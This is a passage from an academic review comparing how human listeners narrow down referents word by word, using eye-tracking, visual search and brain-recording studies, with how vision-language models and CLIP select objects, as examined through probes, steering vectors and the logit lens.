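"Tall" is a problem for the set formula because no fixed set of objects is tall. The formula also cannot express a preference between two objects that both remain possible. Incremental models of pragmatic reasoning do this by giving each object a probability and asking how a speaker would choose the next word:

*P*ₖ(*x*) ∝ *P*ₖ₋₁(*x*) × *S*(*w*ₖ | *w*₁ … *w*ₖ₋₁, *x*).

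Here *P*ₖ(*x*) is the listener's probability that *x* is the target after *k* words, and *S* is the chance that a speaker who means *x* would continue with *w*ₖ. If all objects start out equally probable, and *S* is the same for every object the word fits and zero for all others, then the objects still in the candidate set stay equally probable. The two formulas then agree.

To apply this to the display with two red squares, we assume that the speaker picks one true word at a time from the available sizes, colours and shapes. The speaker prefers informative words, so each word has a weight of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of remaining candidates it fits.

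For the large red square, "large", "red" and "square" each fit two objects. All three words have weight 1/2, so the chance of "large" is 1/3. For the blue circle, "large" has weight 1/2, but "blue" and "circle" each have weight 1. The chance of "large" is therefore 0.5/2.5, or 1/5. Dividing each chance by their sum gives the listener's probabilities, 5/8 for the square and 3/8 for the circle:

| Heard so far | Set formula | Probabilistic version |
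|---|---|---|
| "the" | all four objects | 1/4 each |
| "the large" | large red square, large blue circle | 5/8 square, 3/8 circle |
| "the large red" | large red square | 1 for the large red square |

If a small blue circle replaces the yellow triangle, "blue" and "circle" also fit two objects each. The chance that the speaker uses "large" is then 1/3 for both large objects, so the listener favors neither. This matches the finding that stress helped when there was one contrasting pair but not when there were two.

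The exact numbers depend on the assumed speaker. For example, squaring the weights makes the speaker favour informative words more strongly and raises the square's probability after "large" from 5/8 to 3/4. Weighting informativeness more heavily might be one way to represent stress. A model could keep the right two candidates after "large" and still differ from people by treating them as equally likely.

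### One apple or two

Unlike the phrases in the examples so far, "on the towel" in "Put the apple on the towel in the box" is grammatically ambiguous. It could specify where the apple should go or which apple the speaker means, and only the end of the sentence favours the second reading. Readers usually start with the first because "put" requires a destination. Earlier studies had found that they still prefer it when the preceding text mentions two possible objects.

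Spivey, Tanenhaus and colleagues (2002), in *Eye movements and spoken language comprehension*, tested whether a visible scene would affect how listeners interpret an ambiguous phrase such as "the apple on the towel". They had published part of the data in 1995. Every display contained an apple on a towel, an empty towel, a box, and either a pencil, an apple on a napkin, or a group of three apples. A look at the empty towel suggested that the listener had taken it for the place to put the apple. For comparison, some instructions used the unambiguous "the apple that's on the towel".

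With one apple, listeners looked at the empty towel on 55 per cent of trials after the ambiguous instruction and never after the unambiguous one. The ambiguous instruction also delayed their look at the box, from about 700 milliseconds after the end of the sentence to about 1,300. With two apples, they looked at the empty towel on only 14 per cent of trials, and the wording made no difference. Because the word "apple" left two candidates, they took "on the towel" as a description of which one was meant.

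Another possible explanation is that listeners with two apples in view thought briefly of the empty towel but were too busy looking from one apple to the other to look at it. The display with the group of three apples addresses this. On hearing "the apple", people looked straight at the single apple and rarely at the group, so little kept them from looking at the empty towel. Yet they never looked at it after the ambiguous instruction.

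In the same display, listeners had already found the right apple but still took "on the towel" to describe it. This shows that listeners can expect a description even when they have only one candidate left. Spivey and colleagues attribute this to the phrase "the apple", which normally implies that there is only one. With four apples in view, the phrase alone would be odd, so listeners expect the speaker to add something.

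A second experiment gave a similar pattern with recorded speech. The researchers made the ambiguous instructions by cutting "that's" out of the unambiguous ones, so the speaker's intonation cannot explain the difference between displays. Each experiment had only six participants, and each percentage in the first is based on 16 to 18 trials.

These results are evidence against the idea that people settle the grammar of a sentence before they consult the scene. Listeners may still briefly form both readings and use the scene to choose one. When comparing people with VLMs, it therefore isn't safe to assume that people work out the phrase and then find the object, even though that is a natural way to write a program.

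### Looking at the cake before hearing "cake"

Listeners can start narrowing down a referent before they hear the words that refer to it. In *Incremental interpretation at verbs* (Altmann and Kamide, 1999), participants saw a picture of a boy with a cake and several toys, and heard either "The boy will eat the cake" or "The boy will move the cake". The cake was the only object the boy could eat, but he could move any of them. The study used 16 such scenes, and each of its two experiments had 24 participants.

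In the first experiment, participants judged whether the sentence could apply to the picture. Their first look at the cake after the verb began came on average 85 milliseconds before the start of the word "cake" with "eat", and 127 milliseconds after it with "move". They looked at the cake before hearing its name on 54 per cent of trials with "eat" and 38 per cent with "move".

The judgement task might have encouraged people to guess ahead, so Altmann and Kamide repeated the experiment without it. Looks now came at least about 350 milliseconds later, and with both verbs the average first look at the cake came after its name began. But listeners still looked at the cake before its name more often with "eat" (32 per cent of trials) than with "move" (18 per cent). The task therefore affects how early people look, but they use the verb even when they aren't asked to judge the sentence.

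In the set formula, the verb can supply the starting set, so *C*₀ contains only edible objects after "eat" and all movable ones after "move". But the data again suggest a more graded starting point. In the first experiment, the cake attracted more early looks than the toys even with "move". Altmann and Kamide also asked 50 people to complete fragments such as "the boy will move the", and they named the target object about twice as often as any one of the others. The cake may also have stood out visually, but the starting probabilities *P*₀(*x*) can easily represent expectations of this kind.

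### One hard search becomes two easier ones

Eye movements show which objects people consider as they listen, and search experiments can test whether narrowing down those objects saves them work. In a standard search task, people look for one item among many, and researchers measure how response time grows with the number of items. People find a red bar among many green ones almost as quickly as among a few. Finding a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical ones takes longer with each added item, because every distractor shares a property with the target.

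In *Linguistically Mediated Visual Search* (2001), Spivey, Tyler, Eberhard and Tanenhaus varied the time at which people heard a target's description. In one condition, participants heard the whole question, such as "Is there a red vertical?", before the bars appeared. In the other, they heard "red vertical" while the bars were in view. *Spoken Language Comprehension Improves the Efficiency of Visual Search* (Tyler and Spivey, 2001) reports that each extra bar added about 19 milliseconds to the search in the first condition and about 8 in the second. Going from 5 bars to 20 thus added about 285 milliseconds in the first condition and 120 in the second.

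The reduction in search time is roughly what one would expect if "red" let people ignore half of the bars. Response time for *N* bars can be modeled as *a* + *bN*, where *b* is the time each bar adds. If people search only the red half for a vertical bar, the time becomes *a*′ + *b*(*N*/2). With *b* at 19 milliseconds, each bar on display should add 9.5 milliseconds, close to the observed 8. The constant *a*′ is larger than *a* because people have to wait for the words.

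The original study tested the two conditions in separate blocks of trials, so participants might have adopted a special strategy in one of them. Tyler and Spivey mixed the conditions at random in a new experiment with 18 students and displays of 5 to 20 bars. When the target was present, the search time added by each bar fell from 15.4 to 3.8 milliseconds, and the lower value was not reliably different from zero. The second search may therefore also take nearly the same time however many bars there are. Tyler and Spivey cautiously conclude that each word starts a fairly efficient search, and that the second search works on the results of the first.

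This is better evidence than the looks at the cards that listeners use the narrowed set to find the target. The bars and the words were the same in both conditions, and only their relative timing changed. If the set of red bars played no part in finding the target, it is hard to see why hearing "red" during the search would reduce the time each extra bar adds. The size of the benefit depends on the speed of the speech and the order of the adjectives.

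The experiment also shows that how people search for the same phrase in the same picture depends on when they hear the phrase. People who know the full description in advance seem to look for the combination of red and vertical, while people who hear the words during the search use one property and then the other. A VLM normally has the whole phrase before it answers, so people who hear the phrase word by word may not be the best comparison.

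## How much human steps vary and how well eye movements reveal them

The evidence that listeners narrow down pairs of cards comes mostly from where they look, so it depends on a linking hypothesis, an assumption about what a look reveals about the process behind it. Minor (2026), in *Comparing effect latencies in the visual world paradigm*, notes that researchers still debate the details of this link three decades after the experiments with blocks and cards.

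### What a look shows

A common linking hypothesis is that people look at an object in proportion to how strongly they believe it is the target:

*p*(look at *r* | *u*) ∝ *p*(*r* is the target | *u*),

where *r* is an object and *u* is what the listener has heard so far. Degen, Kursat and Leigh (2021), in *Seeing is believing*, tested this with eye-movement data from Sun and Breheny, whose participants saw two boys and two girls with various objects and heard instructions such as "Click on the girl that has some of Susan's apples". Degen and colleagues showed the same displays to new participants, revealed each instruction a few words at a time, and asked them to guess the target at each stage. The share of guesses that a character received correlated at 0.87 with its share of looks.

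Part of this correlation arises because almost everyone both chooses the target and looks at it by the end of the sentence. After "Click on the", the correlation was only 0.57. An earlier test by Qing, Lassiter and Degen, using data on adjectives, found a correlation in only one condition.

The hypothesis also doesn't cover some looks. In Sun and Breheny's displays, the target was always a child, but after hearing "some" or "all", people also looked at the leftover objects in the middle. Degen and colleagues think people were checking whether any objects, such as apples, were left over.

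The ten of clubs raises the same problem, since it can never be the target either. Listeners may look at the ten because they are keeping track of possible landmarks as well as possible targets. Or they may have only the two fives in mind and look at the card above each one to check whether "below" applies. In both cases they use the relation before the phrase ends, but the looks alone can't show whether they treat the ten as a possible landmark.

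Averages are also ambiguous. If half of all looks go to the left five and half to the right five, each listener may be considering both, or half the listeners may have settled on one and half on the other. Magnuson (2025), in *TRACE-ing fixations in the Visual World Paradigm*, simulated looks as random samples from the activation of competing words, and the average over many trials came close to the underlying activation. Averages can therefore measure graded preferences if people choose where to look this way, but they don't show that people do. Single trials help distinguish these cases. The listener who looked at the left five, the right five and the left five again had probably not settled on one.

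Even a clear pattern of looks can be consistent with several procedures. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) gave four versions of CLIP the pictures and sentences from Altmann and Kamide's experiment with the boy and the cake. They divided CLIP's score for how well each sentence fits its picture into contributions from every pair of word and image patch. In all four versions, the object that the boy could eat stood out more at "eat the" than at "move the", as it did in people's looks.

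CLIP does not search the picture or predict the next word, so Shankar and colleagues suggest that correlations in its training data can produce the effect. Early looks at the cake are therefore good evidence that people use the verb, but weak evidence about how they use it.

### Small displays that people have already seen

Gaze depends on what people see as well as what they hear. Huettig, Rommers and Meyer (2011) point out in *Using the visual world paradigm to study language processing* that a picture can bring an object's name to mind, so people may recognise the spoken word earlier than they would without the picture. They advise caution in applying such results to language without a relevant display. This problem matters less when comparing people with VLMs, which also receive a picture.

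The time people have to study the display matters more. In the original experiments with the apple and the towel, participants could watch the experimenter set out the objects, sometimes for many seconds. In *Language processing in the visual world*, Ferreira, Foucart and Engelhardt (2013) controlled this time by showing the objects on a computer screen, and gave instructions such as "Put the book on the chair in the bucket". Listeners made the classic mistake of taking "on the chair" as the destination only when they had seen the display in advance and it contained few objects.

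Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a preview lets people work out which objects they might have to move and where. After enough similar trials, they may also expect a particular form of instruction. So some of the steps in these experiments may depend on a short list of options that listeners prepared beforehand. Someone who has just walked up to a crowded table would not have that list.

It is also hard to interpret the absence of a look, because a listener may use an object without looking at it, perhaps from memory or from the corner of her eye. Ferreira and colleagues describe a study in which people viewed cluttered scenes, such as a garage, while hearing a sentence that named four objects. The first and last objects each had about an 85 per cent chance of attracting a look within 22 seconds, and the middle two about 10 per cent less. According to *Eye-Movement Suppression in the Visual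 World Paradigm*, the demands of selecting or moving an object can also override the tendency to look at whatever the speaker mentions.

Newer data cover more natural scenes and phrases. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) uses RefCOCO-Gaze, a dataset of eye movements that Mondal and others recorded while people listened to descriptions of objects in photographs. The dataset includes only successful trials, so it cannot show how people go wrong. To train a model on it, the researchers matched each word with a single fixation, which hides any eye movement between candidate objects during one word.

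### Evidence from brain recordings

Brain recordings can test for early narrowing without relying on gaze. In *EEG can Track the Time Course of Successful Reference Resolution*, Brodbeck, Gwilliams and Pylkkänen (2015) showed people three objects for 300 milliseconds, then displayed a question such as "Was the pink fish next to a boat?" one word at a time in the middle of the screen. If only one object had been pink, "pink" was enough to identify it.

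The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. When an adjective showed which object was meant, the voltage at the back of the head was more negative on the side opposite the object's former position, starting about 333 milliseconds after the adjective. The noun did not appear until 600 milliseconds after the adjective, so readers had connected the adjective with one object's location before they saw the noun.

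The final analysis included only 13 participants, and the result was inconclusive when the noun determined which object was meant. But when the adjective had already identified the object, the response occurred again at the noun. People therefore seem to return to an object after identifying it, a repetition that the set formula leaves out.

In a second study, *Language in Context*, Brodbeck, Gwilliams and Pylkkänen (2016) measured the brain's magnetic fields in 24 people and used sounds as well as pictures. Participants might hear three sounds and then read "Was the grunt in the middle?" Activity in the medial parietal lobe, near the back of the brain, was higher about 415 milliseconds after a word that settled the referent than after the same kind of word when two candidates remained. This happened with both sounds and pictures, which suggests that people have a general process for connecting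 words with referents.

Earlier EEG studies also found a sustained negative voltage towards the front of the head, starting about 300 milliseconds after a noun that fits two referents. This supports the idea that people register the ambiguity, but it doesn't show that they represent each candidate separately.

Eye movements may not reveal every object that affects a listener's brain response. In *Combined eye tracking and electroencephalography during referential selection in dyadic interaction*, Brilmayer, Georgis and Schumacher (2026) recorded listeners' eye movements and brain activity while another person told them to move objects on a shelf. Some objects were visible only to the listener. When one of these fitted the speaker's description, listeners rarely looked at it, but their brain response to the object the speaker meant still changed. Because the study was a proof of concept, the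 mismatch between the two measures is more important than the size of the effect.

### Faster speech

The search experiments with red and green bars seemed to show that each word saves people work. Chiu, Rigoli and Spivey (2014), in *Eye-tracking Investigation of Visual Search Strategies When Mediated by Language*, repeated the comparison with 65 students. When the target was present, each extra bar added 8.7 milliseconds if participants knew the description in advance, and 5.5 if they heard it while looking. Hearing the description while looking still helped, but less than in the earlier experiments.

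The benefit also depends on how fast the speaker talks. The original recordings averaged about 3.0 syllables per second. Chiu and colleagues report that Gibson, Eberhard and Bryant (2005) found no benefit at 4.8 syllables per second, although some benefit may have remained in smaller displays. A one-syllable word like "red" lasts about 330 milliseconds at the slower average rate and 210 at the faster one. At the faster rate, listeners may have too little time to narrow the search to red bars before "vertical" begins.

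Jones, Kaschak and Boot proposed that slow speech helps by giving people more time to view the bars before they start searching for the target. This weakens the argument that the benefit must come from narrowing. But Chiu and colleagues found that people who heard the words during the search looked mainly at bars of the right colour, whereas people who knew the description in advance showed no clear pattern. Extra viewing time alone doesn't explain this preference, so both effects may contribute.

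### Adjectives before and after the noun

The order of words changes the intermediate results even when the final referent stays the same. Suppose a display contains a blue star, a blue circle, a blue square and a red star:

| Language | Phrase | Candidates after the first descriptive word | Candidates after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | "the blue star" | blue star, blue circle, blue square | blue star |
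| Spanish | "la estrella azul" | blue star, red star | blue star |

*Adjective position and referential efficiency in American Sign Language* (Rubio-Fernandez, Wienholz and colleagues, 2022) cites eye-tracking evidence that the adjective guides a listener's visual search in English, while the noun guides it in Spanish. A vision-language model that responds to "the blue cup" by first picking out everything blue would therefore mirror an English listener but not a Spanish one.

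American Sign Language allows both orders and requires people to watch the signer. Rubio-Fernandez and colleagues describe a study in which viewers looked at the target during a pause if the first part of the sentence had identified it, then looked back at the signer for the rest. Otherwise, they watched the signer until the end. They could have been narrowing down the candidates while they watched, but their eye movements could not have shown this.

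### What listeners expect from the speaker

Listeners also adjust to how a particular speaker uses words. Gardner, Dix and colleagues (2021), in *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability*, tested this with instructions such as "Click on the large cup". When the display also contained a small cup, people who heard a reliable speaker started looking at the large cup after hearing only "large". Other participants, whose speaker often added unnecessary adjectives and occasionally used the wrong noun, did not look early.

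In the first experiment, participants also learned that the unreliable speaker had a language impairment. In the second, they got no explanation but still adjusted to the speaker. These results partly replicate earlier work by Grodner and Sedivy and extend it to listeners who have to notice the problem themselves.

The probabilistic formula can represent this without changing its steps. In the earlier example with the large red square and the large blue circle, a listener who assumes the speaker prefers informative words gives the square a probability of 5/8 after hearing "large". If the listener instead assumes the speaker picks any true word at random, the speaker has a 1/3 chance of saying "large" for either object, and the square's probability falls to 1/2. The intermediate result differs, but the listener could be using the same procedure with a different estimate of the speaker.

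Contrast effects also vary with the property an adjective describes. Sedivy's original experiments found them for size and material but not for colour. *Perceptual, Semantic, and Pragmatic Factors Affect the Derivation of Contrastive Inferences* reports them for size and colour but not for material, in 97 speakers of English, Hindi and Hungarian. One likely reason is that people can more easily see that two lamps differ in colour than that only one pair of shoes is leather. Brilmayer and colleagues say that whether and when people use the speaker's viewpoint also depends on factors including context, task, culture and available mental resources.

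### Good-enough understanding

People don't always finish analyzing a sentence. In good-enough processing, a term associated with Ferreira's work, they settle on a plausible meaning instead. For example, when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah.

Christianson, Ferreira and others found something similar with "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib". Many readers later said that Anna had dressed the baby, although the full sentence grammatically means that she dressed herself. They understood that the baby was playing but had not fully given up their first interpretation.

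These examples don't involve choosing an object in a scene, but the card task allows the same shortcut. When only one five of hearts has a card above it, "below" is enough to identify the target, so a listener can move the right five without checking that the other card is the eight of clubs. Researchers could test this by having the speaker name the wrong card above the five. Only listeners who check that card should hesitate.

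### Is there one human procedure?

People probably don't share a single set of steps for a model to mirror. The order of the steps changes with the language and when people learn the description, and people may skip steps that the task does not require. Two features are more stable: people use partial information early and can keep several candidates open until later words distinguish between them.

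People use partial information early in both listening and reading, with and without a visible display. They also do so outside the usual laboratory tasks. In *A Methodological Framework for Studying Online Language–Vision Interplay in Human–Robot Interaction*, people followed a robot's instructions, such as "Place the red object vertically on letter I", and their gaze moved to the target objects within 200 to 400 milliseconds of the start of the referring expression. The evidence that people keep candidates open is less direct, because it combines averaged looks, individual trials and brain responses to ambiguity.

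A comparison with a VLM should therefore allow for more than one order of steps. A model that finds the eight of clubs before the fives could still resemble a person who knew the whole phrase before seeing the cards. But if a model selects the left five at "five of hearts" and cannot switch at "eight", it would not resemble the listeners in any of these experiments.

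## Whether vision-language models work incrementally

A listener hears "five of hearts" before "eight of clubs", and this order affects which cards she considers as she listens. For a model that receives the whole phrase at once, the listener's time could correspond to any of three things: position in the text, depth in the layers, or the text the model generates.

### Three kinds of time in a model

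Incremental narrowing would look different in each case:

| What plays the part of time | What narrowing would look like with the card phrase |
|---|---|
| Position in the text | The state at "hearts" encodes both fives, and the state at "eight" encodes only the right one |
| Depth in the layers | At the last word, lower layers encode both fives, and higher layers encode only the right one |
| Generated text | The model writes that two fives of hearts fit, then that only the right one is below the eight of clubs |

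Position in the text seems to be the closest match to time for a listener. Because of causal masking, the model's states at each token of the full phrase are the same as if the phrase had ended there. But the model could store the description at "hearts" and search only at the last token. *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* (2025) classifies language models' input processing as not incremental and their output as naturally incremental, because they generate one token at a time.

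A listener can also revise her interpretation of a sentence as she hears more of it. Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024), in *When Only Time Will Tell*, study restart-incrementality, which means rerunning a model on the sentence so far each time it gets longer. They point out that a causal model has to output one interpretation of an ambiguous sentence and continue, whereas a model that can revise may edit its earlier output. This limit matters less for a VLM that answers only after the whole phrase, because its state at "hearts" can represent a different choice of card from its state at "eight".

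Depth follows a different rule. If *h*(*i*, *l*) is the state of token *i* after layer *l*, then

*h*(*i*, *l*) = *F*ₗ(*h*(1, *l* − 1), …, *h*(*i*, *l* − 1)),

where *F*ₗ stands for the computation in layer *l*. A location that the model works out at "clubs" in layer 20 is therefore unavailable in layers 1 to 20 of every later token, even many words on. A listener who has understood a word has no such restriction.

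*Racing Thoughts* (2024) attributes some errors in language models to this restriction. On its account, information about the subject reaches the question's tokens during a critical window of layers, and the model fails if the subject's state isn't ready by then. Different tokens can also be at different stages of processing at the same layer. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) blocked the contribution of attention from a chosen layer onwards and measured the effect on the next-word prediction. Within the same prompt, predictions at different tokens stabilised over different ranges of layers.

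Narrowing over layers also need not follow the order of the words, which is the order a listener uses. At the last token, the model has access to the whole phrase, so it could apply "below the eight of clubs" before "five of hearts".

Generating text removes the depth limit, because each new token enters at the first layer and can carry a result from the last layer. Written-out reasoning uses this. A model that answers with a single token has only position and depth available.

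### Putting the image or the text first

The order of image and text determines where a VLM could keep its candidate set. If the image comes first, the phrase cannot change the visual tokens, so the model can only track the candidates in its text tokens. If the text comes first, the model can also mark the candidates in the cards' visual tokens.

Neither input order fully reproduces the listener's situation. If the image comes first, the cards are already in view when the words arrive, but the model cannot re-examine a card in light of a word. If the text comes first, the model can examine the cards in light of the words, but every visual token comes after the complete phrase, which is more like the search experiments in which people heard the whole question before the bars appeared.

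Masking also applies among the visual tokens. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) points out that the language model treats image tokens like text tokens, and argues for lifting the mask from them. In the card display, the tokens of the eight of clubs come before those of the five below it. If the text comes first, the five's tokens can therefore combine the phrase with information from the eight's tokens. For "the five above the eight", the five's tokens would come first and could not use information from the eight's. The vision encoder lets patches exchange information in both directions, but it does not receive the phrase.

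Even when the image comes first, a model's text tokens can rely on a small share of the visual tokens. In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) blocked the flow of information from chosen visual tokens to the text in LLaVA-1.5. Performance stayed stable when they blocked up to 90 per cent of the visual tokens, starting with those that had the weakest attention links to the text. Blocking the 10 per cent with the strongest links cut performance by more than half on one test of reading text in images. But the ranking takes each visual token's strongest link to any word and averages it over all layers, so it cannot show whether the model starts with two cards and ends with one.

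Putting relevant text first does change how a model represents an image, though the benefit can be small. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, tested this with LLaVA-OneVision 7B. They used the value vectors of its visual tokens, which are what attention heads copy to other tokens, to find the image region that a referring expression describes. The score measures how well the selected region overlaps with the correct one:

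| Text before the image | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| None | 64.8 |
| A caption of the image | 65.3 |
| An unrelated sentence about croissants and tea | 64.4 |

The caption described the whole image and might not mention the target, so this does not test what the referring expression itself would do in that position. The gain was larger in a harder task, labelling the parts of night-time motorway scenes. Text that correctly described the setting raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2, while text describing a city street in daytime lowered it to 62.1, so the effect depends on the text's content.

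Text-first input also has a drawback. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) points out that it puts the entire image, often hundreds of visual tokens, between the question and the answer.

### A mark on the relevant object

With text-first input, VLMs appear to mark the object that a question is about. Song and colleagues looked for this mark in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, using pictures of simple coloured shapes. They asked three kinds of question:

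- **Counting**, such as "How many shapes are red in the image?"
- **Yes/no**, such as "Is there a circle shape in the image?"
- **Spatial**, such as "What shapes are above the green square?"

In the first two cases, the referents are all the objects with the stated property. In the spatial case, the referent is the one object in the stated relation to the landmark.

The researchers trained a linear probe for each layer and each task to distinguish referents from other objects by their visual tokens. In Qwen, the probes' accuracy started near chance (50 per cent) and peaked in the middle to late layers. The researchers then replaced the question with an empty text, a description of all the objects in the picture, or a description of three objects that were not there. With all three replacements, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. The model therefore marks an object only when a question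 or instruction makes it relevant, not whenever the text mentions it.

To test whether the model uses this mark, the researchers ran it on each picture with two questions that had different referents. They took an object's state when it was the referent, subtracted its state when it was not, and averaged the differences over many pictures. This gave a steering vector, a pattern they could add to or subtract from an object's visual tokens.

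Suppose a picture shows a green circle with a red circle on its left and a blue triangle on its right, and the question asks what is to the left of the green circle. Subtracting the vector from the red circle and adding it to the triangle should make the model name the triangle. In 1,000 test cases per task that Qwen had originally answered correctly, such changes had the intended effect about 60 per cent of the time for counting and nearly always for yes/no and spatial questions. Random vectors of the same length did worse.

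Destroying information can also produce the intended answer, which complicates this comparison. For instance, a strong random vector can make the model miss the only green shape and change its count from one to zero. Song and colleagues therefore excluded steering strengths at which random vectors began to produce the intended answer.

The mark is also fairly general. Vectors from one task usually worked in the others, although the spatial vector did not transfer well to counting. Vectors from the artificial pictures also worked on 100 photographs. The lower success rate for counting suggests that the model also uses other information.

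This is good evidence for the presence and use grades of mirroring. The model has an intermediate result that represents which object is relevant, and its answer depends on that result. People also have to select an object, so the model shares at least this coarse step with them.

The evidence for incremental narrowing is much weaker. The probe's accuracy rises over the layers, which shows when the referent becomes distinguishable from the other object, but not whether the model marked both earlier and then removed one mark. The model might also mark the landmark, the green circle, which the researchers left out of the spatial probe by labelling it neither as a referent nor as a non-referent.

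Researchers could help settle this with the card display by training the probe on simpler questions and then applying it to "the five of hearts that is below the eight of clubs". If the model narrows the candidates over layers, the probe should mark both fives in lower layers and only the right-hand five in higher ones. If it resolves the phrase from the inside out, the probe should mark the eight of clubs early and never mark the left-hand five.

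Song and colleagues do report one sequence of steps. Several layers after the referent becomes detectable, the model starts to represent that object's colour and shape more strongly. To test whether this sharpening matters, they froze the states of the object's visual tokens from a chosen layer onwards. This reduced the model's preference for the correct colour or shape over that of the other object, even when the freezing began in the last layers. The model seems to select an object and then sharpen the properties it needs for the answer. These steps occur in order across the model's layers, whereas a listener processes a sentence word by word.

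The mark also cannot explain how the same models answer when the image comes first, which Liu, Kamath and colleagues describe as the usual order. The model must then select the object in its text tokens, so a finding about one order may not apply to the other.

### The cake effect in CLIP

Shankar and colleagues made the most direct comparison with a visual world experiment, and found a counterpart in CLIP to people's early looks at the cake. They used 18 of Altmann and Kamide's pictures, each with one sentence of the "eat" kind and one of the "move" kind.

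The researchers divided CLIP's score among pairs of one word and one image patch, set negative contributions to zero, and scaled the rest to add up to 1. They then measured target preference, the target's share minus the average share of the other objects. For example, if the cake is the target and has a share of 0.5, and the other objects average 0.1, the target preference is 0.4.

The table shows how much higher target preference was with verbs like "eat" than with verbs like "move". The last column reports a test of whether this advantage shrank at the noun, as expected if the noun identifies the object regardless of the verb.

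| CLIP version | Advantage before the noun | Advantage at the noun | *p*-value for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 0.262 | −0.007 | 0.062 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.227 | 0.055 | 0.141 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.263 | 0.115 | 0.292 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (quickgelu) | 0.318 | −0.034 | 0.014 |

All four versions showed a statistically significant advantage before the noun. The drop in that advantage at the noun was significant in only one version, although it was significant in an analysis that combined all four (*p* = 0.005). That analysis treated each version like a participant in an experiment, so it had a small sample of four.

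The result also depends on how Shankar and colleagues processed the contributions. Without normalisation, none of the versions showed the effect. It appeared in three versions with one alternative method and in two with another. They chose the method that worked best, and they excluded a fifth version of CLIP because its contributions for the target were already negative at the verb. The effect may well be real, but these choices make it less certain than the *p*-values suggest.

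A more basic problem is that CLIP processed the complete sentence. The researchers encoded "The boy will eat the cake" once, calculated each word's contribution, and then summed the contributions up to and including each word. They justified this by noting that CLIP's text encoder uses causal masking, so "cake" cannot affect the state at "eat".

This justification is incomplete. CLIP compares the picture with a single vector for the whole sentence, and the method divides up the resulting score. How much "eat" contributes to that score can depend on later words, even though the state at "eat" does not. For instance, "cake" could make the sentence vector more sensitive to the food-related part of "eat". Both sentences end in "cake", but this could strengthen the link between "eat" and the cake without affecting "move" in the same way.

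The attributions therefore break down a finished result and don't show how CLIP reached it. A cleaner test, based on restart-incrementality, would be to give CLIP "The boy will eat the", calculate the contributions, and compare them with those for "The boy will move the". If the cake still stands out, later words cannot be responsible. Even then, the test would show only what CLIP can do with part of a sentence, not that it goes through these parts when it processes a whole one. Shankar and colleagues say that their word-by-word results are not a model of incremental processing.

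They also note that the effect might come from a fixed association between "eat" and cakes rather than a prediction based on the sentence so far. The original human data have the same limitation, because Altmann and Kamide changed only the verb. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the verb and change who is eating.

### Comparing layers with human processing

In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tested whether changes from layer to layer help predict how people process a question. They studied 18 language models, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two vision models that recognise objects.

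The study used the logit lens to track how an answer develops. This method applies the model's final output step to the states of earlier layers, giving the scores the model would produce for each answer if it stopped there. One task was to name the capitals of countries and US states. Some questions had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago instead of Springfield for Illinois. On these, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B scored the tempting answer higher in its middle layers and the correct one higher in later layers. The much smaller GPT-2 scored the tempting answer higher throughout, while the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored the correct one higher throughout.

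Hu and colleagues measured these changes in several ways. One measure is the layer from which the model consistently prefers the correct answer. Another, called "change of mind", is based on the difference in log probability between the correct answer and the tempting one. The model scores 3 if this difference falls to −3 in a middle layer and ends at +2, and 0 if it never falls below zero. Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, except that the change-of-mind score was not higher in tasks on gender stereotypes and logical arguments.

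The researchers then compared the models with human data, including accuracy, response times, use of the backspace key and the paths of mouse movements. They predicted these data from the models' final answer scores, then checked whether adding a layer-by-layer measure improved the prediction. It did in many cases, including for the vision models and when the baseline used scores from a middle layer instead. But many individual measures explained almost none of the variation in the human data. Larger models were better predictors in some tasks and worse in others.

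These results suggest that people and models need more processing for similar questions. This is a closer similarity than giving the same answers, but two quite different procedures could both take longer when there is a tempting wrong answer. Hu and colleagues say they compare summaries of the whole process and do not try to match particular layers with particular moments in a person's processing.

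A study of reading comes closer to such a match. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) derived next-word probabilities from the internal layers of language models. Earlier layers corresponded better to how long readers look at a word, a fast measure, while later layers corresponded better to slower measures such as the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. This is some evidence that the order of a model's layers resembles the time course of processing a single word, but it doesn't show that layers correspond to the successive words of a phrase.

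Competing referents don't always affect models as they affect people. In *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave five language models short stories in which a phrase such as "the metal furniture" referred back to a chair. People read the phrase more slowly if the story also mentions another typical piece of furniture, such as a desk. The researchers used surprisal, which is higher when a model assigns a word a lower probability, as a stand-in for reading time. In four of the five models, surprisal varied as expected with how far back the chair appeared and whether the story's title drew attention to it. None of the five showed the expected pattern in the experiment with competing furniture.

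Surprisal may be a poor measure of competition, since a model can assign a phrase high probability without having identified what it refers to. The card display would allow a more direct test. If each card had a different letter on it and the question asked for the target's letter, researchers could apply the logit lens at the end of the question. If the model narrows the candidates over layers, the letters on the two fives should first become more probable than the other five letters, and then separate from each other. But a model may convert a card's location into a letter only in its last layers, and the logit lens would then miss any earlier narrowing.

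### Models trained on human gaze

Some models process a phrase word by word because researchers have trained them to predict where people look. Mondal, Ahn and colleagues (2024) collected the RefCOCO-Gaze dataset for *Look Hear*, with 19,738 recordings of eye movements from 220 people who heard descriptions of objects in photographs. The speech began 200 milliseconds after each photograph appeared, so the listeners had almost no time to study the scene beforehand, unlike participants in many earlier experiments.

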